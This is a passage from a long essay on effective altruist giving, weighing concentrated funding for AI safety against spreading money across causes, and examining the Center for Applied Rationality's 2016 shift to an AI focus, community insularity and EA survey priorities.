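Doubts about a charity don't change this result, because they are already part of the fractions. The charity that looks best may only be the best at marketing itself, but that is a reason to lower its estimate and compare again. Splitting the money helps only if the lower estimate makes the two charities equal.

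Yudkowsky gave similar advice. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, quotes him advising a new billionaire to buy "fuzzies", the pleasant feelings that come from helping, separately from "utilons", or units of good. The billionaire could get the feelings by helping a poor student who is about to drop out of college, then choose the main gift by calculation alone. On this view, someone who gives half to AI safety and half to a local hospice, hoping for both feeling and impact, does badly at both. Econlib (2008) doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, since people feel good about a donation only if they believe it makes the world better.

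The usual defence of splitting donations is risk aversion. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, answers that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* concludes instead that aversion to risk and aversion to unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide a gift.

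Lara Buchak's theory can show how far caution justifies splitting donations. Suppose a donor can give to two unrelated charities, each with an even chance of saving ten lives with her money and otherwise saving nobody. Splitting the money keeps the expected number of lives saved at five but cuts the chance of saving nobody from 50 to 25 per cent. Under the version of the theory that squares the chance of beating the worst outcome, the split is worth 3.1 lives and the single gift 2.5. But if one charity would save more than 15 lives instead of ten, under the same rule she should give it everything. People who favour AI usually claim a much larger advantage for it than that.

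Small donors also have practical reasons to split their giving. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* mentions that a donor may become demoralised when her only charity fails, and may find it easier to get information from charities she already supports. A token gift to each would be enough to make getting information easier, and she could still give most of her money to one.

### When a donor can change the returns

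Landsburg's approximation fails when a gift is large compared with the budget it adds to. The Ethical Economist, a blog that advises readers against diversifying, makes an exception for a donor who can fill a charity's budget. In AI safety, that donor need not be rich. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports such work, was about $8,200 in late 2022. Some people who have pledged a tenth of their income give more than that in a year. Such a donor might fully fund one researcher and need to look for another, who could also work on AI safety.

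Changing which cause is best is much harder. According to Econlib, only someone extremely wealthy and extremely generous could do it. The following table quantifies "extremely", assuming that AI safety and another cause each already receive $100 million a year from other people, and that doubling a cause's funding halves the good done by its next dollar.

| Donor's budget for the year | Share to AI if its next dollar starts out twice as good | Share to AI if it starts out ten times as good |
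|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% | 100% |
| $400 million | 75% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 70% | 99% |
| $5 billion | 67% | 93% |

The donor should start to split after $100 million if AI has a twofold lead, and after $900 million if it has a tenfold lead. So if the lead is large, Landsburg's conclusion holds for much larger donors than his argument about small gifts suggests. Yudkowsky's advice to the billionaire also allowed for splitting, since he said to leave the best charity once its next dollar did less good than a dollar to the next charity on the list.

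Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes in 2026 is hard to justify if AI has a tenfold lead. Defending it means arguing that the lead is smaller, that good AI projects run out faster than in this model, or that the causes can't be compared on a common scale. Coefficient Giving mainly makes the last argument. Snowden also thinks that the most persuasive reasons for splitting money across causes apply to large grantmakers and not to typical individuals, but those reasons only require some splitting, and how much depends on the size of AI's lead.

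Small donors can act like a large one without meaning to. If 100,000 people each give $1,000 on the same advice in the same week, they move $100 million, though each may have assumed their own gift was too small to matter. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate on Scott Alexander's former blog Slate Star Codex, Ozy Brennan argued that most individuals should give to one charity, but that the right charity differs from person to person, so a society of effective altruists would still fund many things.

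Alexander replied that Brennan had conflated two reasons to diversify. One is "low-hanging fruit", meaning that a cause's cheapest opportunities run out. The other is "disaster aversion", the wish to avoid losing everything to a single mistake. He thought diversifying looked less necessary once people separated the two. Low-hanging fruit doesn't require each donor to split their giving, because donors who can see how much a charity has already raised will move on when its returns fall. Only disaster aversion could justify keeping money away from a cause whose next dollar still does the most good.

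### Questions of fact

Another objection is that worldviews mix facts with values. Whether AI will transform the world by 2030 is a question of fact, and the answer is the same whether a donor cares about hens or future generations. A funder that learns something about it should use that information when allocating all its money.

For example, suppose AI work does 30 units of good per dollar if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 2 units if it doesn't, while health work does 5 units either way. If the chance of an early arrival is 10 per cent, AI work does 4.8 units in expectation, slightly less than health work. If the chance is 20 per cent, AI work does 7.6. The two are equal at about 11 per cent. A funder whose estimate rises above that should move everything to AI until returns fall, but one with a fixed health budget will keep spending it on health.

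The problem has arisen in practice. GiveWell, whose estimates guided Open Philanthropy's health grants, allowed for much less disruption from AI than the 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, seemed to require. The gap may be justified if AI takes a long time to reach poor countries, but someone should check. Separate budgets make it easy for each team to keep its original forecast.

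Defenders can answer that the numbers are too weak to justify such large shifts in funding. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of the figures in a single expected-value calculation would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust". In the example above, a forecast that went from 10 per cent to 12 and back to 9 would move the entire budget twice, making it impossible to build a field of research or a network of clinics. Expert forecasts of advanced AI have changed by far more than this within a few years.

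Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, gives another reason for caution in an interview that *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes. He said that the internal logic of many causes is compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder may want to step back before committing fully to one. His example was comparing hens with people, where his point is more convincing than it is on AI timelines. Someone can accept every fact about hens and still hesitate over how much they matter, whereas doubts about a forecast can be handled by lowering the probability. But Berger's caution also applies to the possibility that the whole calculation has a flaw nobody has noticed, which a probability for AI in 2030 doesn't include.

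A funder could partly accommodate the objection by keeping separate budgets for separate values but using the same forecasts in all of them. Bed nets and AI safety can both serve people alive today, so they would have to compete within one budget on lives saved per dollar. AI work would get most or all of that budget if spending $100 million on it lowered the chance of extinction by clearly more than 2.4 in a million, the reduction needed to match a good health charity. A funder who only wants to protect concern for people alive today would have no reason to reserve money for nets.

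Splitting is easier to defend when the disagreement is about values that cannot be compared. Option A might do 6 units of good according to one moral view and 2 units of harm according to another, while option B does the reverse and a compromise option does 1 unit of good on each view. Splitting the money equally between A and B does 2 units of good on each view, which beats the compromise. But a donor who is unsure between moral views may not face this choice. Preventing a hostile AI looks good whether one counts future generations or only the living, so uncertainty between those two views is no reason to split.

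### Exchange rates that shift from year to year

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, thinks that fixed budgets make a funder contradict itself. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) starts from the fact that grants reveal how a funder values one kind of good against another. If a funder prefers 10 units of good in cause A to 2 in cause B, and 3 units in B to 5 in A, then it must value a unit in A at between 0.2 and 0.6 of a unit in B.

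Keeping a fixed split between causes can lead to inconsistent choices when opportunities change. Suppose a funder gives the same amount to people and to animals every year. An extra $1 million buys 10 units of human benefit in both years, but it buys 100 units of animal benefit in year 1 and only 20 in year 2, perhaps because the easiest campaigns are over. By not moving $1 million from people to animals in year 1, the funder acts as though 10 human units are worth more than 100 animal units. By not moving $1 million from animals to people in year 2, it acts as though 10 human units are worth less than 20 animal units, which contradicts its choice in year 1.

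The contradiction leads to a worse outcome than the funder could have achieved. If the funder had moved $1 million to animals in year 1 and $1 million back in year 2, people would have lost 10 units and then gained 10, while animals would have gained 100 and then lost 20. People would have been no worse off overall, and animals would have been 80 units better off. Economists call a change that helps someone and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. Sempere's argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how much a hen is worth, so advocates for people and advocates for hens should both accept the swap.

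One fix Sempere considers is for the worldviews to trade with each other, as delegates do in a moral parliament. He dislikes this because the agreed exchange rate would be "dangling", meaning it would depend on things like which side bargains harder. He prefers that the funder work out how much it values each kind of good, then spend so that the last dollar does equal good in every cause and every year.

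He accepts that nobody can do this yet. He considers estimates fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. But he guesses that developing better methods would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. He also admits that he knows little about how Open Philanthropy worked internally and that its real system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticizes.

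A good reply to the example is that the annual budget is at fault. Advocates for hens could have gained the same 80 units without a deal by spending $1 million of their year 2 money in year 1. In a passage from its 2018 update that Sempere quotes, Open Philanthropy describes buckets that would hold capital and could save it for later, which suggests that it meant to allow something like this. The swap also requires foresight. If $1 million had bought 200 animal units in year 2 instead of 20, the same deal would have left animals 100 units worse off.

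Swaps that involve AI are harder. Advocates of AI safety might offer to borrow $1 million from the hen budget now and repay $2 million in 2036, arguing that the next few years matter most. They could make the same offer in each of the next two years, with growing alarm. Those who expect extinction can also promise repayment easily, since they don't expect anyone to be around to collect. The hen budget exists partly in case the AI advocates are wrong, so it shouldn't rely on their judgement of when to lend. The lender would need to set conditions in advance, such as ending the loans if a named forecast has not come true by 2029.

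Part of Sempere's complaint also depends on how a funder defines its budgets. If farming ended except for one flock of hens, an animals-only budget would spend its millions on that flock while people died of malaria. Under the animal worldview Karnofsky described in 2018, people matter too, so a funder following it would move the money to helping them.

### The same complaint on behalf of animals

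Consistent exchange rates would not necessarily send money to AI. In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the EA Forum that most of Open Philanthropy's near-termist money should go to animals. Such a case can be strong, since Open Philanthropy's own early figures favoured hen campaigns over bed nets for anyone who valued a year of a person's life at less than 10,000 hen-years.

Someone who put the figure at 100 would see a hundredfold lead for hens and, with logarithmic returns, give them 99 per cent of the two causes' combined budget. A defender can reply that hens may feel much less than people assume, that there are only so many competent campaign groups to fund, or that the two kinds of good can't be measured on the same scale. The first two replies affect the size of the lead. Coefficient Giving makes the third to people who want more money for AI, and that reply fails against both groups of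 critics if it fails against either.

Critics of spreading money across causes therefore don't necessarily favor AI. On Clatterbuck's estimates for the next few generations, a funder that abolished its buckets would take money from health and might give more of it to hens than to AI. Someone who wants the money to go to AI needs an argument for ranking AI above hens, such as the size of the long-term future, and Sempere's objection doesn't provide one.

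### Attention, talent and public messages

People's time is harder to divide than money. A founder who spends half her week on AI safety and half on factory farming may get much less than half as far in each, because both fields take years to learn and important decisions can't wait until she returns to that field. The case for giving one's time to a single cause is therefore stronger than Landsburg's case about money. It applies less to a funder that hires separate specialists for each field, since only the people at the top split their time.

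A fairer objection is that spreading across causes pulls talented people away from AI. How much the work on AI loses depends on what those people would otherwise do. If a foundation closed its hen programme, some of the programme's ten campaigners might become good advocates for AI regulation, but few could do technical research. Others would leave for another animal charity, and the work on AI would gain only the money that had paid their salaries.

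Money spent on other causes doesn't always come at AI's expense. A funder may already support every AI project that it thinks worthwhile, in which case the complaint is about its standards. One test is to compare the AI projects it turns down with the last health grants it makes. At Coefficient Giving's current limit of $100 for a healthy year of life, $10 million buys 100,000 such years. If extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of 8.2 billion people, an AI project of the same price would match this by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.3 in a million. Rejected projects that plausibly met this standard would be good evidence that spreading across causes had weakened the work on AI, even for donors who ignore future generations, but the evidence would be only as good as the guesses about what each project would have achieved.

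Spreading money across causes may also weaken public warnings about AI. A listener who hears that AI could soon kill everyone, and then learns that the speaker's organisation spends most of its money on other things, might reasonably wonder how seriously to take the warning. That is a problem for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. For a funder that puts the chance at 10 per cent and is unsure what would lower it, a mixed budget accurately reflects its beliefs, and acting more certain would mislead people.

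Defenders also deny that spreading across causes divides a fixed amount of altruism. Salmon's *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, criticizes him for assuming a constant total, which Salmon says fits nobody he knows. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (Read the Sequences) that most potential supporters wish they did more good than they do, so fighting over which cause is best may reduce total altruism. People keep money in separate mental accounts, and a dollar they don't give to one cause may never reach another.

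This is a real concession from someone who thinks AI matters most, but it doesn't always favour spreading across causes. Suppose a person who hears only about AI gives $1,000 to AI safety, while a person who hears about AI and malaria gives $800 to each. The second approach raises $200 less for AI and $800 more for malaria nets, so it does more good only if a dollar for AI does less than four times as much good as a dollar for nets. If the second person would have ignored an appeal about AI alone, the broader appeal raises more money for both causes.

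Besides, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are giving away their own money, not the movement's. They may care about hens, sick children and the distant future without believing that any one of these should get all of it. Critics can still ask whether the split serves those values well, as Sempere does, but donors who value several things are not making a mistake just by funding several causes.

The last defence of spreading is that AI projects may share an error. People in AI safety read many of the same arguments, so a portfolio of 20 AI projects may depend on one assumption, such as that researchers can do something useful before advanced AI arrives. If that assumption has a 30 per cent chance of being false, and AI work does 10 units of good per dollar when it is true and nothing when it is false, AI work averages 7 units per dollar, against a reliable 1 for health. A funder with $100 million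 who puts $10 million into health gives up 60 million units in expectation, about 9 per cent of the total, but is certain to do at least 10 million. Someone who only maximises expected value should refuse that trade. A person who would be ashamed to have spent a fortune and helped nobody might accept it, but the trade moves only a tenth of the budget, and moving half would need other reasons.

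## Whether an exclusive focus on AI distorts judgement

A funder who hedges against a mistake about AI still needs people who would notice the mistake. Critics doubt that an exclusive focus on AI produces such people. They worry that someone who thinks about one danger all day, among colleagues who fear it too, will start to judge every argument, technique and acquaintance by whether it helps against that danger. Their criticism could be correct even if AI is the most important problem.

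The best-documented case is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which presented its workshops as cause neutral until it announced a focus on AI safety in December 2016. Donors and former participants argued publicly about the change. Anna Salamon, who often led CFAR, later published a frank account of what had gone wrong.

### Why CFAR chose AI safety

Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and thought that poor collective reasoning held the field back more than a shortage of supporters did. She argued that making AI safe was a research problem, and that nobody yet had opinions others could copy to solve it. CFAR would therefore teach thinking skills to the small groups most likely to matter, such as AI researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and people fascinated by reasoning itself. She asked her readers whether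 they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who did.

She called this "Brier-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. She contrasted Brier-boosting with "signal-boosting", which means getting more people to repeat your opinions.

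Salamon also wanted an organisation with a simple, clear mission, but she struggled to state it. In a discussion on Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, she suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help wording it better. The apparent contradiction disappears if people discover better methods when they explore freely, because an organisation that wants those methods for AI safety then has a reason to let some of its staff forget about AI for a while. CFAR planned to keep running some workshops of this kind, as well as its general ones, partly because it needed the fees.

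Several people told Salamon that they also thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that CFAR should stay neutral for that very reason, since an explicit focus on AI would put off people whom a neutral CFAR could attract. She replied nine days after the first post. *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016) lists what students could still expect. CFAR would try to give them all the information they wanted, even if the staff thought some of it was misleading or might lead to the "wrong" conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it.

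A commenter explained the first promise with a political example. Alice, a social democrat, knows a lot about some government policy, and Bob, a libertarian, asks her about it. She could give him only the evidence for her own side, everything relevant that she knows, or whatever someone with his views would find credible. CFAR was promising to do the second or third. A student who asked whether AI is dangerous would then hear about the long record of failed predictions in AI as well as Bostrom's arguments.

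Salamon admitted that she had handled the matter badly. Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed her lapses on poor planning, not deceit, and expected that a clearer mission would make it easier to keep her word.

### What the critics predicted

The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's official position is that AI risk is the most important cause, and its staff spend their working days and most of their evenings with people who agree, they will be tempted to discover, teach and discuss only the methods of reasoning that support that position. Students will then get the best available tools for becoming worried about AI, which may not be the best tools for thinking. Even perfectly honest staff would miss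 what people with other kinds of minds could have taught them.

The lawyer also thought that outsiders could not check progress on AI risk. Anyone can look up the average global temperature, and someone who has spent ten years fighting nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows the work is going badly. Only experts can judge work on AI safety, and CFAR hoped to train those experts. The lawyer asked how many of them would still be able to accuse their teachers of failure.

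The lawyer welcomed CFAR's seminars for AI researchers but did not want CFAR to run only those. Each quarter, CFAR could run four AI seminars, or two AI seminars and two general ones. The lawyer expected the harm from CFAR cutting itself off from everyone else to outweigh the good done by the two extra AI seminars, and so thought full specialisation would increase the risk from AI. Neither side had numbers for this, but someone who cares only about AI could accept the objection, which makes it better than a plea for variety.

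In a comment on the first post, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a reader who agreed that AI safety was important worried that students would feel pressure to accept the community's view instead of thinking it through. The reader suggested leaving CFAR alone and creating a second organisation for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. Another commenter, who had enjoyed a CFAR workshop that May, had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be". The commenter added this qualification because the two organisations shared staff and offices.

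In the second thread, two donors withdrew their support, one less firmly than the other, while a third said they would continue. One of the two who withdrew had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes and offered to give more than before to a cause-neutral replacement. The gifts were modest, so their loss is better evidence of what a few supporters had valued than of financial damage.

### Openness and coordination

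That donor's suspicion supports one reply to the critics, that CFAR's priorities had affected its work before it announced them, so it could only state them or hide them. One commenter thought it "clearly a bad idea for staff to pretend they have no viewpoints", though they still wondered whether two organisations would be better. Donors could now decide knowing what they were funding. The lawyer appreciated the openness but thought it would not be enough, because an organisation that is honest about a bias can still have it.

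Another commenter argued that counting seminars missed the main benefit, which was coordination. If everyone in a group is dedicated to AI safety, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, members can make plans that depend on one another. The commenter argued that members could not rely on each other in the same way if CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly cause neutral.

Suppose three researchers are considering leaving their jobs for a joint project that needs all three. Each who leaves gains 2 units if both colleagues join and loses 4 if either doesn't. A researcher who is 80 per cent sure of each colleague thinks there is a 64 per cent chance that both will join, so she expects to lose 0.16 units by leaving and stays in her job. If she is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance is 98 per cent and she expects to gain almost 1.9. The project and the researchers' real intentions are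 the same in both cases, but the project happens only if they trust each other's commitment.

This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the whole organisation had to specialise. The three researchers need to know about each other, and they could learn that at a seminar for committed AI researchers while CFAR ran general workshops for everyone else. The commenter thought the benefit would be hard to quantify and distrusted anyone who was confident that it was small. That is a reason not to dismiss the benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the disadvantages for the lawyer.

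Coordination also makes a shared mistake more harmful, because people who have planned around an assumption have a reason not to question it. The people most likely to question it may already have left, as the two donors did. One reader of Salamon's first post took coordination further and suggested that the community choose a leader for whom many of its members would make sacrifices. Others objected that this would create a single point of failure and discourage new ideas. The same objections apply, less strongly, to a group that organises itself around one belief.

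The supporter of coordination added that giving up cause neutrality might persuade others to take AI more seriously. It might, but persuading people by a show of commitment is close to the signal-boosting that Salamon said CFAR would avoid.

### What happened at CFAR

CFAR never became purely an AI organisation. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question session, it offered to discuss why it did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research and "wouldn't be happy doing only that". It also asked whether it should choose a less general name. From 2018 to 2020 it ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. CFAR's *May Newsletter* (2019) reported valuable cross-pollination, with material from its computer science workshops making its way into the general ones. A bias towards methods that persuade people about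 AI could have spread in the same way.

In 2022 Salamon concluded that something like this had happened at CFAR. In *Comment reply*, which she described as personal guesswork, she tried to explain why it had made less progress than she had hoped on an art of reasoning. She had meant to help people think, not to persuade them of anything. But when she chose what to teach, she was often influenced most by whether a technique made people look like they would help with AI risk as she saw it.

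Salamon's main example was "internal double crux", an exercise of about 90 minutes in which a person holds a conversation between two sides of themselves. One side argues from what they believe in the abstract and the other from what they actually expect to happen, until both can accept the same answer. Salamon had based it partly on how mathematicians reread a proof until they can see why the theorem has to be true. CFAR featured it prominently in its workshops for computer scientists and for MIRI's summer fellows, largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

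Salamon later suspected that the exercise often let the more articulate side win even when it was wrong. One man, whom she called Bob, had burned out doing AI safety work. After a session with her, he said he was no longer very worried about burning out. He went back to the work and burned out again about a year later. She had several similar stories about other people and topics.

Her account closely matches the lawyer's prediction. It also suggests that CFAR broke its promise to avoid methods that work only if students don't know the reasons for them. A participant who knew that the staff had promoted an exercise because it persuaded people about AI would probably have trusted the result less.

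But the case is weaker evidence against an exclusive focus than it first appears. Salamon's account is one person's recollection, and nobody ran a comparable organisation without an interest in AI. She also thought that most of the goals participants brought to the workshops, such as doing well in a career, rewarded influencing people more readily than understanding the world. A CFAR devoted to careers or public speaking might have had similar problems. AI safety probably made the problem worse, because it is so hard to tell whether work on it is succeeding. A commenter on *Comment reply* noted that AI safety lacks good feedback even more than teaching rationality does, but thought that CFAR had got quite far. Salamon said that working with MIRI's researchers had sometimes provided useful feedback, since they could tell whether a technique had helped them with a concrete problem.

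According to *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), in which Salamon asked for donations, most of the money donated to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in other ways. CFAR therefore had the same incentive during the four years when it called itself cause neutral, and the 2016 announcement mostly made an existing pressure public.

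CFAR stopped most of its work for about five years after 2020. Its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) reports the group's first general workshop since 2022. Salamon writes that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people into AI safety or persuade them about AI policy. She regrets that she used to judge participants mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate or spread the group's culture, and that she was too frightened and tired to take an interest in anyone else. She plans to close CFAR if it can't cover its costs without the old promises.

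Some of Salamon's former colleagues are not reassured. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director, responded to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), which announced the relaunch, by warning that some staff had agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before participants' interests. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 per cent of participants. He gave few details, and another commenter complained that nobody can answer such a general accusation. Sabien did not say that the agendas concerned AI, so his warning supports Salamon's worries about how staff treated people more than the charge of monomania.

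### People who stay because they agree

The charge of monomania is usually made against the whole community, not just CFAR. One version holds that members' agreement about AI is weak evidence for their view because people who disagree leave. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument about AI and 200 find it convincing. If 60 per cent of the convinced and 5 per cent of the others stay involved, the community has 120 believers and 40 doubters. Three-quarters of its members then accept an argument that persuaded only a fifth of those who heard it, though nobody has been dishonest.

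Salamon's preference for inviting back participants who might work on AI safety would have strengthened this effect. Outsiders noticed something similar. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the suspicion academics used to have of the field to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

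Rationalists can answer that the same selection happens in every field. People who think malaria is unimportant rarely become malaria researchers, but their absence is not evidence about malaria's importance. An argument has to be judged on its steps, and some people who correct for selection still find the danger serious, as Ozy Brennan did in arriving at an estimate of 1 per cent. Transformer reports that safety research has become popular in ordinary computer science departments, which did not select their students for having read Yudkowsky. Students also follow jobs and fashion, so their interest is only modest support for the argument.

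This charge is a good reason to ignore how many people in the community agree, and it applies to effective altruism as a whole. People who dislike comparing charities by impact drift away from the movement, so near-unanimous support for such comparisons among those who remain is also weak evidence. Surveys in which the most committed members rank AI highest are consistent with the charge, but equally consistent with people finding the argument stronger the longer they study it. One advantage of a movement that works on several causes is that people who doubt the focus on AI can stay and argue, whereas the clearest option for doubters at CFAR was to stop donating.

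### When the means replaces the end

In his May 2025 essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Matt Reardon (Mjreard) worries mainly that even a group that chose AI for good reasons can forget those reasons. He compares organisations that tone down their aims to gain influence with a politician who starts as an idealist, compromises to stay in office, and ends up voting for things he never believed in. People do the same in private life when they decide that a certain house or job will make them happy and keep pursuing it long after they have forgotten why.

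His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He criticises BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, for a summary reading that covered discrimination, copyright infringement and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he considered serious. He several times met people who had finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about human extinction. He understands the strategy, which is to attract impressive people first and let them learn the rest on the job, but he doubts they will learn it if nobody around them talks about it.

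Defenders of the trend toward focusing only on AI say it is more honest, because effective altruist groups had long measured their success largely by how many people moved into AI work. Mjreard replies that this assumes what is in dispute. If the aim was to help people do the most good, someone with an unusual talent for animal advocacy might have been right to choose animals, and a newcomer might have found a flaw in the case for AI. A group that recruits only for AI rules out both possibilities.

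Rationalists answer that fear of extinction should make people more careful, because wishful thinking could kill them. Yudkowsky has argued that people reason best when they are trying to protect something they care about other than their own cleverness. Salamon had hoped that focusing on AI would make CFAR more careful in this way, but found that it mostly didn't. Someone who builds a wall to protect a village from floods learns within a season whether it works. CFAR could easily tell whether people were changing careers, but not whether its workshops were making AI safer.

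Rationalists can also say that the essay describes other people. Mjreard complains that successful organisations avoid saying plainly that AI might kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares say so in the title of their book. MIRI's move away from technical research also suggests that its leaders were still judging their methods by whether they served the goal. The drift he describes is a bigger danger for moderate groups that want influence in government. Pessimists are more exposed to a problem raised by a commenter on his essay, who thought that people who expect AI very soon take shortcuts in their reasoning because they believe they have no time to check their assumptions.

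The drift is not specific to AI. A hen charity can come to care more about the number of corporate pledges than about the hens, and a health charity can keep a programme running because its staff are good at it. Supporting several causes helps if people regularly compare them, but a funder with separate budgets may rarely do so, and each team can then lose sight of the purpose. Mjreard recommends that people who work on AI periodically look at factory farming or the death of a child from disease and explain why their project matters more. A hen campaigner could do the same with AI.

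### Animals

A narrower complaint is that people who think only about human survival lose their concern for other beings. Mjreard describes a retreat of about 25 people, nearly all interested in AI, and guesses that three or four were vegetarian or vegan. He would have expected about 70 per cent at an effective altruist retreat a few years earlier. He says he fictionalised the retreat, so the figures show only his impression of a trend. A commenter also objected to using diet as the measure, because giving up meat is a very inefficient way to help animals compared with the alternatives. Someone who eats chicken and donates to campaigns against cages may well do more for hens than a vegan who does not donate.

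Critics often point to Yudkowsky, who has said he doubts that animals such as pigs and chickens are conscious. He thinks conscious experience probably requires a mind to represent itself in a way that theirs do not. If he is right, these animals have no interests to neglect. He could hold this view whether or not he worried about AI, and other rationalists reject it, so the focus on AI alone can't explain it.

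Doubt about whether animals are conscious doesn't by itself justify ignoring them. Suppose a donor counts a person's year as worth 100 hen-years, and on that basis estimates that cage campaigns do 100 times as much good as bed nets. If she gives hens only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and measures value in human years, the campaigns still do ten times as much expected good. The two come out equal only if she is about 99 per cent sure that hens feel nothing. Someone that confident about such a hard question should be able to say what would change her mind.

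The better rationalist answer is that AI work also helps animals, or at least doesn't harm them, because an AI that killed everyone might kill animals too. This argument holds for extinction but fails for futures in which people stay in control and build bigger animal farms. An AI safety movement that counted only human deaths would have no reason to prevent those futures.

But the same complaint applies to a donor who gives everything to bed nets, or a foundation that ignores effects on animals in its health budget. Working on many causes helps the beings that someone in the movement has already argued for. Hens have a budget at Coefficient Giving partly because people argued for them, but a movement with ten causes could overlook wild animals or digital minds as easily as a movement with one.

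### Alarm and the AI companies

The most serious accusation is that worrying about AI helped create the danger. In the CFAR thread, a supporter listed the Future of Life Institute, a group working on AI and other catastrophic risks, among CFAR's successes. The institute's leaders had attended CFAR workshops, and volunteers inspired by CFAR had helped it hold a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers. Musk then pledged $10 million to AI safety in January 2015, and that December he helped found OpenAI, whose founders presented it as a safer way to develop the technology. Several of its staff later left to start Anthropic, partly because they wanted more focus on safety, and the two companies now compete to build the most capable systems. In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start it.

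Altman had reasons to tease a critic, and the sequence of events doesn't show that CFAR or the conference caused Musk's decision. Still, *What’s going on at CFAR?* mentions the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies". Salamon connects this tendency with a habit of deferring to others about what will have good results in the distant future. Someone who has learned to accept large downsides because a respected person says that it will "help with AI risk somehow" is easy to recruit for a company that makes the same claim. She hopes, without much confidence, that workshops that teach people to trust their own observations will weaken the habit.

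Yudkowsky answers that he told people not to build dangerous AI. He has criticised OpenAI since its beginning and now wants a treaty to stop the race, so the companies acted against his advice. Rationalists can add that large technology firms were already investing heavily in AI (Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014) and that somebody would have built these systems even without the warnings. Both points reduce the blame but do not remove it, because warnings can make listeners hurry to build AI themselves, as MacAskill feared. If the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by even a year, researchers had one year less to make it safe.

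A movement that funds many causes can also be accused of distorted judgement about AI. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was also funding farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in the hope of making the company more careful. Spreading money across causes did not prevent that grant, because the decision depended on a judgement about AI, and the staff who worked on animal welfare or criminal justice had no particular reason to question it.

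## What surveys and grants show about priorities

Few effective altruists want to put all resources into AI, although it has become one of their two highest priorities. The best evidence comes from the EA Survey, in which researchers have asked members about causes since 2015. The evidence on rationalists is weaker, and grant records mostly reflect the priorities of a few very rich people.

### What members want

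In the 2024 edition, about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. About 70 per cent rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share did so for global health and poverty. AI received the top rating from 35 per cent and global health from 30 per cent. Pandemics came next, followed closely by animal welfare, which divided people more. Animal welfare received the top rating from 21 per cent, against 15 per cent for pandemics, but more people wanted it to have only modest resources.

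The shares who called AI, global health, animals, pandemics and mental health the top priority add up to 106 per cent, so some people must have given the top rating to more than one cause. The 35 per cent for AI may therefore include people who rated another cause just as highly. At least half of the respondents thought every cause on the list, including climate change and mental health, deserved significant resources.

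A second question is more relevant to the dispute because it asked people to divide the movement's resources by percentage. According to Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents gave an average of 36.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0 per cent to anything else. These averages add up to almost 106, perhaps because some people skipped a category. Scaled to 100, they are about 35, 33, 23 and 9. Individual answers varied widely, and a few people gave everything to one category.

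The "longtermist" category included all global catastrophic risks, but the label fits AI awkwardly. A reader asked where someone should put AI if they fear it will kill people now alive. The researchers replied that respondents who rated AI highly gave much more to the longtermist category, so most of them seem to have put AI there.

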